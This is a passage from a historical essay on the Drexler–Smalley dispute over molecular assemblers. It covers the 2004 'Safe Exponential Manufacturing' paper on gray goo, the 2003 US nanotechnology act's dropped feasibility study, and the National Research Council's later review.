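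Bueno writes that Drexler dealt with neither half of Smalley's dilemma, that chemistry in water is limited and that chemistry without it is a mystery. This seems too harsh, because Drexler chose chemistry without water and gave some account of it. He wrote that chemical groups fixed next to the reaction site could replace the solvent or catalyst used in a flask. He also noted that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes, for example by depositing them from vapor. But when Smalley asked what the new chemistry was, Drexler referred him to *Nanosystems* and to Merkle's calculations without naming a single reaction that anyone had carried out in this way.

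Smalley complained in the last letter that Drexler had walked out of the room where they were going to discuss "real chemistry." He agreed that pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He compared it to pushing a boy and a girl together and expecting them to fall in love. Drexler had said that a designer who gets the wrong product should choose different conditions or a different target. Smalley replied that he had never seen a convincing argument that the reactions that work would amount to more than "a very, very short list." He also took Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as implicitly admitting that the idea could not work, which doesn't follow. Freitas and Merkle, who had no working design either, observed that a single one would prove an assembler feasible, while proving it impossible means ruling out every design.

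Smalley and Drexler were also discussing different machines. Smalley wrote throughout about the self-replicating nanobot that Drexler had described in 1986, while Drexler defended the factory he had described in 1992. The difference matters for the risk of gray goo but not much for the dispute over chemistry, because the factory's smallest devices would still have to make molecules react by positioning them.

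### Whether a push can steer a reaction

In the mathematical part of his final argument, Smalley said that a reaction has to follow a particular path through a space of many dimensions, and that an arm with a few directions of movement cannot keep it on that path. Each atom's position takes three numbers to specify, so the space for 15 atoms has 45 dimensions. The position and orientation of a rigid tool take only six numbers, three for each.

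The physicist Richard Jones of the University of Sheffield doubted that Drexler's plan would work, but he thought this argument was wrong. In *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, he pointed out that it would also rule out ordinary chemistry, where nobody steers the atoms. He described the atoms' possible arrangements as a landscape in which height stands for energy. The starting molecules lie in one valley and the products in another, with a mountain pass between them. Atoms jostled by heat nearly always take the pass, because they almost never have the energy to climb the peaks. Fixing one reactant to a surface and holding the other leaves fewer ways for the reaction to go wrong.

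As evidence he cited an experiment by Hla and colleagues with a scanning tunneling microscope, which moves a very sharp metal tip across a surface and can also push molecules around. They used the tip to bring together the parts they needed from two iodobenzene molecules, and joined them into biphenyl. Jones suspected that Smalley's argument would have ruled this reaction out. He added that the experimenters had worked at 20 K, or 20 degrees above absolute zero, and had used electrons from the tip to change the molecules chemically, because putting them next to each other was not enough.

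Jones's argument refutes the claim that no arm could guide a reaction, but it is weaker against the short list. A flask reaction can succeed despite making some unwanted product, because the chemist can separate it out, whereas an assembler that puts an atom in the wrong place produces a faulty part.

### How scholars have read the exchange

Bueno thinks the exchange got nowhere because the two men lacked common standards, which philosophers of science call incommensurability. Drexler reasoned as an engineer and wanted to show that a design broke no physical law, while Smalley reasoned as a chemist and wanted effects that someone could produce and detect in a laboratory. Both men accepted that nobody could build an assembler without suitable microscopes. Bueno takes this as common ground and, on that basis, finds Smalley's demand for detectable results the more adequate approach.

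The difference in temperament is real, but Bueno exaggerates it. In his second letter in the magazine, Drexler discusses catalysts, side reactions and reaction rate theory, which are chemists' subjects. Jones judged one of Smalley's main arguments using undergraduate chemistry, without taking Drexler's side.

*Bounding an emerging technology* (Kaplan and Radin, 2011) puts more of the responsibility on the magazines, arguing that publications close to science but outside its formal journals reduced complicated uncertainties about nanotechnology to two opposed camps. The December feature fits this account well, because its yes-or-no format left out the view that assemblers might be possible but very hard to build. Readers were less divided by profession than one might expect. By Merkle's count, in the Foresight Institute's *Letters about Drexler/Smalley debate*, five of the eight letters that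 the magazine printed in January 2004 supported molecular manufacturing, one opposed it and two seemed skeptical. Merkle was not neutral, however, and eight letters are too few to establish what readers in general thought.

### Jones's objection

Jones's own doubts were about how the machines would run once the reactions worked. In Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004), he wrote that rigid molecular machinery probably breaks no physical law but is the approach least likely to deliver results. At room temperature, heat shakes and bends every part of a machine that small. Surfaces also attract each other strongly, so moving parts tend to stick. Drexler's designs have to resist both effects, whereas living cells use them. Cells have floppy molecules that change shape as water hits them, and components that come together by sticking.

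He debated this at the University of Nottingham in August 2005 with David Forrest, by then president of IMM, and John Storrs Hall, chief scientist of the nanotechnology software company Nanorex, who had both helped write the 2001 reply. In the published record (Scott, Jones and Moriarty 2005, in *Nanotechnology*), Jones and Hall drew opposite lessons from ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the molecule cells use as fuel. Jones said it was more than 95 percent efficient because it exploits random motion. Hall said it has an electric motor and a shaft, which suggested to him that the nanoscale suits mechanical engineering rather well.

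Jones turned his doubts into research questions in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, published on Soft Machines. Drexler had calculated that the tip of a molecular arm would wobble by less than the width of an atom. Jones accepted the method but wanted simulations of whole machines, including the mountings, which would wobble too. He noted that the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* had turned out much too low wherever they could be compared with detailed simulations. Extra friction produces extra heat, which makes parts more likely to change shape. Some tiny diamond crystals already do so by themselves and end up with a coating like graphite.

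Drexler's side had partial answers. Forrest cited measurements of extremely low friction between nested carbon nanotubes. In a forum discussion, *the hard limits of hard nanotech*, one participant observed that adamantane, a ten-carbon piece of diamond with hydrogen on its surface, can melt at 270°C and crystallize again without turning into graphite. The participant also noted that microscopes routinely position their tips with atomic precision at room temperature. These examples show that heat doesn't make precision or stable diamond fragments impossible, but they are little evidence of how a machine with many moving parts would behave.

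Contamination may be the hardest of Jones's problems. A single stray molecule of water or oxygen could react with the machinery, so a nanofactory would need an extremely good vacuum inside while still taking in raw materials and passing out products. Forrest proposed a rotor with pockets that fit only the wanted molecule. He also said that a system able to build with atomic precision could keep contamination out, but conceded that nobody had one yet. Jones could imagine the technology working in a near-perfect vacuum at three degrees above absolute zero, but he could not see how Drexler would get there from machines that work in water, the route Drexler had proposed in the December exchange.

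### The quarrel over fear

Smalley ended his last letter by describing a recent talk to about 700 students near Houston. The students had been asked to write essays on why they were "nanogeeks," and he had read the best 30. He wrote that nearly half assumed self-replicating nanobots were possible, and that most were deeply worried about the future. He told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children."

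Thirty essays from one school district are weak evidence, and Smalley did not say where the students got the idea. Baum mentions two likelier sources than a technical book from 1992: Joy's essay and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), in which a swarm of nanomachines escapes. But both Joy and Crichton used an idea that Drexler had popularized, so Smalley's complaint had some basis.

Drexler had answered the underlying charge in April. He wrote that he had always treated the danger of abuse as a reason for the United States and its allies to do vigorous research. He predicted that calming the public with false claims of impossibility would eventually fail and expose Smalley's colleagues to "a destructive backlash." The prediction assumed that the claims were false, which was the question in dispute, and he offered no evidence for it. He also asked Smalley to support an independent scientific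 review of molecular manufacturing, which Peterson had called for before a House committee that month. He repeated the request in December, and Smalley ignored it both times.

Foresight went further and suggested that Smalley was protecting the NNI, which paid for his research. He may have been, but Foresight had its own reasons to want federal money for molecular manufacturing, and neither side's motives are evidence of whether a carbon atom will stay on a diamond surface.

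### How many reactions work

The technical quarrel comes down to something that experiments could settle, namely how many mechanosynthetic reactions work reliably. Smalley expected very few and Drexler expected enough to build a wide range of products. "Reliably" is a demanding word here. If each step fails with probability p, and nothing corrects the errors, the chance of completing n steps without a mistake is

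(1 − p)ⁿ.

For a part that takes a million steps, a failure rate of one in a hundred per step gives practically no chance of success. A rate of one in a million gives about a 37 percent chance, and one in a billion gives 99.9 percent. A useful experiment would therefore repeat a reaction a great many times and count the failures, then do the same for other reactions.

The laboratory evidence that the two sides cited by 2005 fell far short of this. Forrest's main example was an experiment published in 1999 by Ho and Lee of Cornell University. They used a microscope tip to pick up a single carbon monoxide molecule from a silver surface, carry it to an iron atom and bond it there, and they could repeat the operation. Forrest concluded that positional assembly was "experimentally proven." That was true for one small molecule, but Ho and Lee worked at 13 K and used electric current to pick up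 and release the molecule, much as Hla and colleagues had used electrons to make biphenyl. Neither experiment built up a solid or tested the diamond reactions that Drexler and Merkle had in mind.

The evidence for those reactions came from calculations. When a member of the Nottingham audience asked whether there was a known chemistry for building something atom by atom, Hall named a recent paper by Drexler and Damian Allis on transferring carbon as the best so far, but called it "fairly preliminary stuff." He also admitted that the standard software for simulating molecular machines gave very poor results in many cases that interested him. Jones still described a true mechanosynthetic step as a goal.

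Freitas and Merkle had been more hopeful in 2004, when they suggested that the first molecular assembler or nanofactory might arrive between 2015 and 2019. They based this on the 45 years between the first hand-operated self-copying device and the first automatic one, and applied the same interval to microscopic machines. Neither an assembler nor a nanofactory was built in that period. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a research effort that grew out of their work, has kept a list of unsolved technical problems since 2001 and has added the criticisms by Jones and the Nottingham physicist Philip Moriarty. It describes the list as lengthy and almost certainly incomplete.

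Jones once said that if he had to referee a $50 million proposal to develop molecular manufacturing, he would turn it down, give the applicants $2 million to work on his six questions, and ask them to come back in two years.

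## Drexler's 2004 paper on gray goo, and what the disputes cost

In December 2003 Drexler told Smalley that his nanofactories contained no swarms of nanobots. Six months later he made the point to a wider audience in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing," a four-page paper he wrote with Chris Phoenix, director of research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a nonprofit Phoenix had co-founded a year and a half earlier. *Nanotechnology*, a journal of Britain's Institute of Physics, published it as an opinion piece on June 9, 2004. Drexler and Phoenix argued that people could have molecular manufacturing without ever building anything like gray goo.

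### Growth without replicators

Phoenix and Drexler kept the arithmetic that had led Drexler to self-replication in 1986. A fabricator that places a million carbon atoms a second makes a bit less than a nanogram a year, so making a kilogram a year takes roughly 10¹² fabricators. If only the first one could build others, at Freitas's minimum of 100 seconds each, the job would take about three million years, so each new fabricator has to help build more. Molecular manufacturing depends on the resulting doubling, which is the "exponential" in the paper's title. But the doubling does not require any machine that can copy itself unaided. The Foresight Institute's press release for the paper, *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), compares the process to the way blacksmiths' tools led to automated industry, with each set of tools making the next.

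In a nanofactory, the fabricators sit in fixed positions and make tiny blocks, which larger machines join into bigger blocks, and so on up to the finished product. Merkle had worked out this scheme, called convergent assembly, in 1997. If each stage joins eight cubes into one cube twice as wide, 20 stages can turn blocks 100 nanometers wide into a product 10 centimeters wide. The product can be another nanofactory. Phoenix and Drexler called such a system autoproductive, meaning that people can use it to build a duplicate of it, but only with substantial outside help.

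A runaway replicator would have to move around, carry a description of itself and turn natural materials into parts. A nanofactory, fixed in place and supplied from outside, does none of this. The Institute of Physics press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), describes a robot arm removed from the factory as being "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket."

Some of these safeguards would be easier to remove than others. Anyone could give a nanofactory a memory chip with its own plans on it, but giving it the ability to digest wood or soil would be much harder, as Freitas had argued in 2000. The need for special chemicals therefore does more for safety than the lack of stored plans. This is a problem for the October 2004 revision of the Foresight Guidelines, which defines a replicator as a device that contains both the equipment and the instructions to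 build devices like itself. A nanofactory with that memory chip would seem to qualify, although it would still sit on a desk and stop working when deliveries of the chemicals stopped.

### The dangers that remained

In *Nanotech guru turns back on 'goo'*, Rincon (2004) reported for the BBC that Drexler said the gray goo scenario was "well within the realm of physical law." In the abstract of their 2004 paper, he and Phoenix conceded that people could use advanced nanotechnology to build dangerous replicators, "with great difficulty and little incentive," and wrote that governments could and should prohibit this. Drexler had argued at length against bans in 1986, but this one was much narrower and close to the moratorium that Freitas had proposed. Merkle's objection about the 0.01 percent still applied, and Foresight repeated it in the October Guidelines.

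The claim about incentives is the weakest part of the argument. Drexler put it more strongly in Times Higher Education on June 18, writing that there was "no incentive for anyone" to do the engineering. That is plausible for manufacturers, who would have a simpler and more efficient machine available, but less so for people who want to do harm. The October Guidelines compare stopping such people to controlling computer virus writers, many of whom had no commercial motive either. By April 2006, Jacobstein (2006) accepted in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* that a sophisticated terrorist group might build autonomous replicators as a weapon of mass destruction, though with considerable difficulty. He also accepted that someone might reprogram a defensive "immune system" to attack itself, which is close to what Joy had feared from active shields.

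Phoenix and Drexler worried more about ordinary weapons than about replicators, which they thought would be harder to build and less likely to attract investment. In the Institute of Physics release, Phoenix warned that a convenient, large-scale manufacturing system could make powerful weapons "in unprecedented quantity," leading to an arms race or a war. The word "safe" in the paper's title therefore applies only to the machinery, because a desktop system that can quickly double its own capacity can use that capacity to make missiles.

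### Whether Drexler retreated

Rincon wrote that Drexler had "backed away from his famous claim." The Institute of Physics release says that he "admits" self-replicating machines are not vital, "contrary to previous understanding." *Grey Goo in Perspective*, the release from Phoenix's own organization that Treder (2004) sent to a mailing list, is milder, saying only that the two experts had put the fear in perspective.

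Drexler had changed his mind about production by 1992, when he described a factory in *Nanosystems*. His view of the danger had changed much less, since even in 1986 he worried more about abuse than about accidents. Foresight Institute's *New beginnings in nanotechnology policy* includes the statement that he had "thoroughly backed away" from gray goo, but adds that he had repeatedly called it extremely unlikely over the previous decade. Freitas had concluded in 2000 that gray goo replicators would take deliberate effort to build, and Drexler's letters to Smalley had already described the harmless factory. Little in the 2004 paper would have surprised a reader who knew all this, apart from how firmly it ranked weapons above gray goo as a danger.

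Still, "myth" was an unfair word for what the public believed. In its release, the Institute of Physics blamed science fiction writers for the misconception, but those writers had taken it from Drexler's most widely read book. His allies had also helped sustain it. The central rule of the 2000 Guidelines was about replicators, and Foresight's website carried Freitas's calculations of how fast they could consume the biosphere.

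Drexler accepted some of the blame in Times Higher Education. He wrote that he should have started describing desktop factories sooner, to replace the image of swarming nanobugs with "a bulky machine with a fan, small rubber feet" and no ability to wander. He also wished he had picked a less catchy name than gray goo, and suggested "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication." He did not regret raising the danger, and thought describing only the benefits would have been irresponsible. A blunter version, that he wished he had never used the term at all, is usually cited to Giles's 2004 news report in *Nature*, *Nanotech Takes Small Step Towards Burying 'Grey Goo'*. That version leaves out his view that the warning itself was right.

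The October 2004 Guidelines also look more like a change of emphasis than a reversal. Foresight turned the rules into scorecards so that researchers, companies and governments could rate themselves from 0 to 5 on each point. One new point was that designs for molecular manufacturing should "make no use of self-replicating machines." Replicators, previously the expected method, became an exception that needed approval. Foresight kept the older safeguards for assemblers because it thought somebody would probably develop them anyway.

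### The alarm of 2002 and 2003

By the time the paper appeared, the worst of the publicity was over. Crichton's *Prey* had come out in 2002. Prince Charles raised concerns about nanotechnology at the end of April 2003, and tabloids in several countries put gray goo on their front pages, according to ETC Group's *Nanotech Un-gooed!* (2003). ETC Group, a Canadian organization that campaigns on new technologies, had its own concerns about nanotechnology. On April 28, BBC News' *Sainsbury cool on 'nano-nonsense'* (2003) reported that the British science minister, Lord Sainsbury, had played down on the radio the idea that goo would wipe out humanity. In June, Highfield's *Small cause for concern* (2003), in *The Spectator*, said the prince's great worry was swarms of nanomachines. The prince wrote in the *Independent on Sunday* in July 2004 that he had never used the expression "grey goo."

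It is hard to tell how many people were frightened. ETC Group itself remarked that nanotechnology was still little known outside scientific and business circles. But industry and governments freshly remembered the European fight over genetically modified food, and may have reacted to the headlines more than the public did. The argument then moved to the more ordinary question of whether nanoscale materials already on sale were safe, which had nothing to do with assemblers. ETC Group's *Nanotech News in Living Colour* (May or June 2004) reported that governments in Europe and North America were openly discussing whether existing safety rules were adequate for these materials.

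Scientists who wanted to calm people down sometimes went beyond the evidence. The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering held a workshop as part of a study for the British government, and many participants thought that self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible, according to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003). Drexler had this sort of statement in mind when he complained of "false scientific denials." The study's final report, in July 2004, was more careful. It found no evidence that anyone would develop such machines in the foreseeable future, which Drexler could have agreed with. A member of the working group, writing in Physics World, welcomed the report as common sense after a run of scare stories.

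### The study that Congress dropped

The clearest loss for molecular manufacturing came in Washington. In May 2003 the House of Representatives took up a bill to give federal nanotechnology research a permanent basis in law. The bill, printed in the House Committee on Science's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), called for an outside review that would include a "Study on Molecular Manufacturing." Reviewers would examine the state of the technology, identify the main barriers and try to reach a consensus on whether it was feasible. If it was, they would estimate when it might be possible on a commercial scale and recommend a research agenda. This was nearly the independent review that Drexler was asking Smalley to support. The House passed the bill by 405 votes to 19, according to the National Institutes of Health's summary, *Nanotechnology Research and Development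 Act of 2003*.

The version that became law on December 3, the U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), instead orders a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" is feasible (Section 5(b)). Chemists already routinely used self-assembly, in which molecules with matching shapes and charges stick together. Glenn Reynolds, who had worked on the Foresight Guidelines, likened the new study to one on whether integrated circuits were possible.

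The best evidence about who wanted the change comes from the people who lobbied for it. Rawstern (2003), in *Molecular Nanotechnology*, collected statements from both sides for a trade website. In one, the journalist Howard Lovy said that Nathan Tinker, executive vice president of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, had told him that the alliance complained to Senator John McCain's staff about the study of molecular manufacturing and "self-replicating nanoscale machines." The alliance wanted the government to concentrate on technologies with a market within about 15 years. Its head, F. Mark Modzelewski, mocked the idea that "some devious cabal" had removed the study. Tinker's account reaches us secondhand through Lovy, and lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their influence, but the account is specific and came from Modzelewski's deputy.

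Comparing the two texts complicates the story that fear of gray goo killed the feasibility study. Both versions also order a second study, on safety, whose first listed topic is self-replicating nanoscale machines. Congress kept that topic, along with encryption, defensive technologies and the release of such machines into nature, all familiar from the Foresight Guidelines. It deleted "distribution of molecular manufacturing development" from the list. So lawmakers were willing to order a study of the replicators that supposedly embarrassed the industry, but not of whether molecular manufacturing would work. That fits Tinker's argument about return on investment better than a wish to avoid frightening people.

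Modzelewski gave *U.S. News* another reason, saying that the "legitimate scientific community" had no interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions," according to Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*. He was much ruder in private, calling Reynolds's writings "nutty diatribes" in an e-mail to him. The New Atlantis, a journal sympathetic to Drexler, replied that Congress thought it was funding Drexler's vision. It quoted a Texas congressman who had told the House in November that the country was moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication."

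The act authorized about $3.7 billion for five agencies over fiscal years 2005 to 2008 and earmarked none of it for molecular manufacturing. Researchers in that field could still apply for grants like anyone else. The printed exchange with Smalley came out two days before the act became law, too late to affect the wording, though Smalley had been making his case in Washington for years.

### What the National Research Council found

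The dropped study took place after all, in a reduced form. In an interview in Rawstern's *Self-Assembly*, a newsletter from late 2004, Peterson says that the committee in charge was puzzled by the new wording and was reading the bill's history to find out what Congress had meant. The committee held a workshop in February 2005, and its findings appear in *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of the National Research Council's review of the NNI. The committee quickly answered the official question, since self-assembly obviously works, and then chose to consider whether factories could build complex systems with molecular precision.

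The committee found relevant experiments that neither Drexler nor Smalley had mentioned in their letters. In the 1990s, Joseph Lyding's group at the University of Illinois coated silicon with a single layer of hydrogen and used current from a microscope tip to remove chosen hydrogen atoms. The pattern was stable at room temperature, unlike most earlier arrangements of single atoms. Australian researchers later used the method to place single phosphorus atoms in a silicon crystal. Lyding's method is closer to Drexler's scheme for diamond than moving carbon monoxide on cold metal is, because Drexler's scheme also involves stripping hydrogen from a hard surface at chosen points. But the method was very slow, and the committee saw a "vast gulf" between it and mass production.

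The committee took no position on the main question. It accepted that Drexler's arguments used established science, but it could not reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency of such factories. It found the subject hard to judge because so few of the key ideas had been demonstrated experimentally. It placed Drexler's work outside the mainstream of both science and engineering, and compared it with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets and with studies of space elevators. Drexler's supporters could find the first comparison encouraging because space rockets eventually worked, but nobody has built a space elevator.

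The committee gave no date and no research plan, both of which the House had wanted if the technology proved feasible. It did recommend funding researchers who could test the theory with experiments, much as Jones had advised. The deletion in 2003 seems to have hurt Drexler less than his supporters feared, because a committee with the original instructions would have faced the same shortage of experiments. A formal study of molecular manufacturing might still have given the subject some standing with grant-making agencies.

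### Why the program stayed marginal

Drexler blamed the fear of gray goo, at least in part, for a quarrel that held back research. In his account, researchers in other fields denied that his machines were possible because they wanted to separate their work from the scare. His account has some merit, since Smalley complained about the scare and also denied that the machines were possible, and chemists who depended on grants had little to gain from being associated with Drexler.

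The doubts are older than the scare, which is a problem for this explanation. *Whole Earth Review* printed a critique of nanotechnology by Garfinkel (1990), with a rebuttal from Drexler, ten years before Joy's essay. In 1995, Nelson and Shipbaugh found that feasibility was in dispute. George Whitesides, as quoted by the science writer Philip Ball, objected that assemblers were "less the solution of a problem than the hope for a miracle," which has nothing to do with danger. Recombinant DNA also frightened the public and many scientists in the 1970s, but it still attracted money and talent because the experiments worked.

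Competition for the name "nanotechnology" and for federal money probably harmed the institutes more than fear did. Once the name covered most work below 100 nanometers, Drexler's allies were a tiny minority in a field they had helped make famous. Companies selling coatings and sunscreens had an interest in keeping federal money on work close to their own products, as Tinker admitted. But the institutes would have competed better if they had had results to show. Drexler reached the public in 1986, six years before he published a full technical case. The institutes then put much of their effort into books, conferences and guidelines, and by 2004 they had a large audience but almost no laboratory evidence.

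The shortage of experiments seems the best single explanation, although it partly resulted from the others. The program could not win grants without demonstrations, which it could hardly produce without funding. A small, cheap experiment was the obvious way to break this cycle, but Drexler's circle mostly offered calculations.

Research on some of the necessary tools went ahead without the program. Open Philanthropy later found that academics paid little explicit attention to atomically precise manufacturing, but that DNA nanotechnology and scanning probe microscopy were active fields. In Rawstern's 2004 newsletter, Drexler had himself proposed using designed proteins and DNA to build the first generation of molecular machines. He named David Baker, who later shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design, as one of the people whose work pointed toward this approach. Drexler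 gave up the contested word "nanotechnology" and, in his book *Radical Abundance* (2013), called his proposal atomically precise manufacturing.
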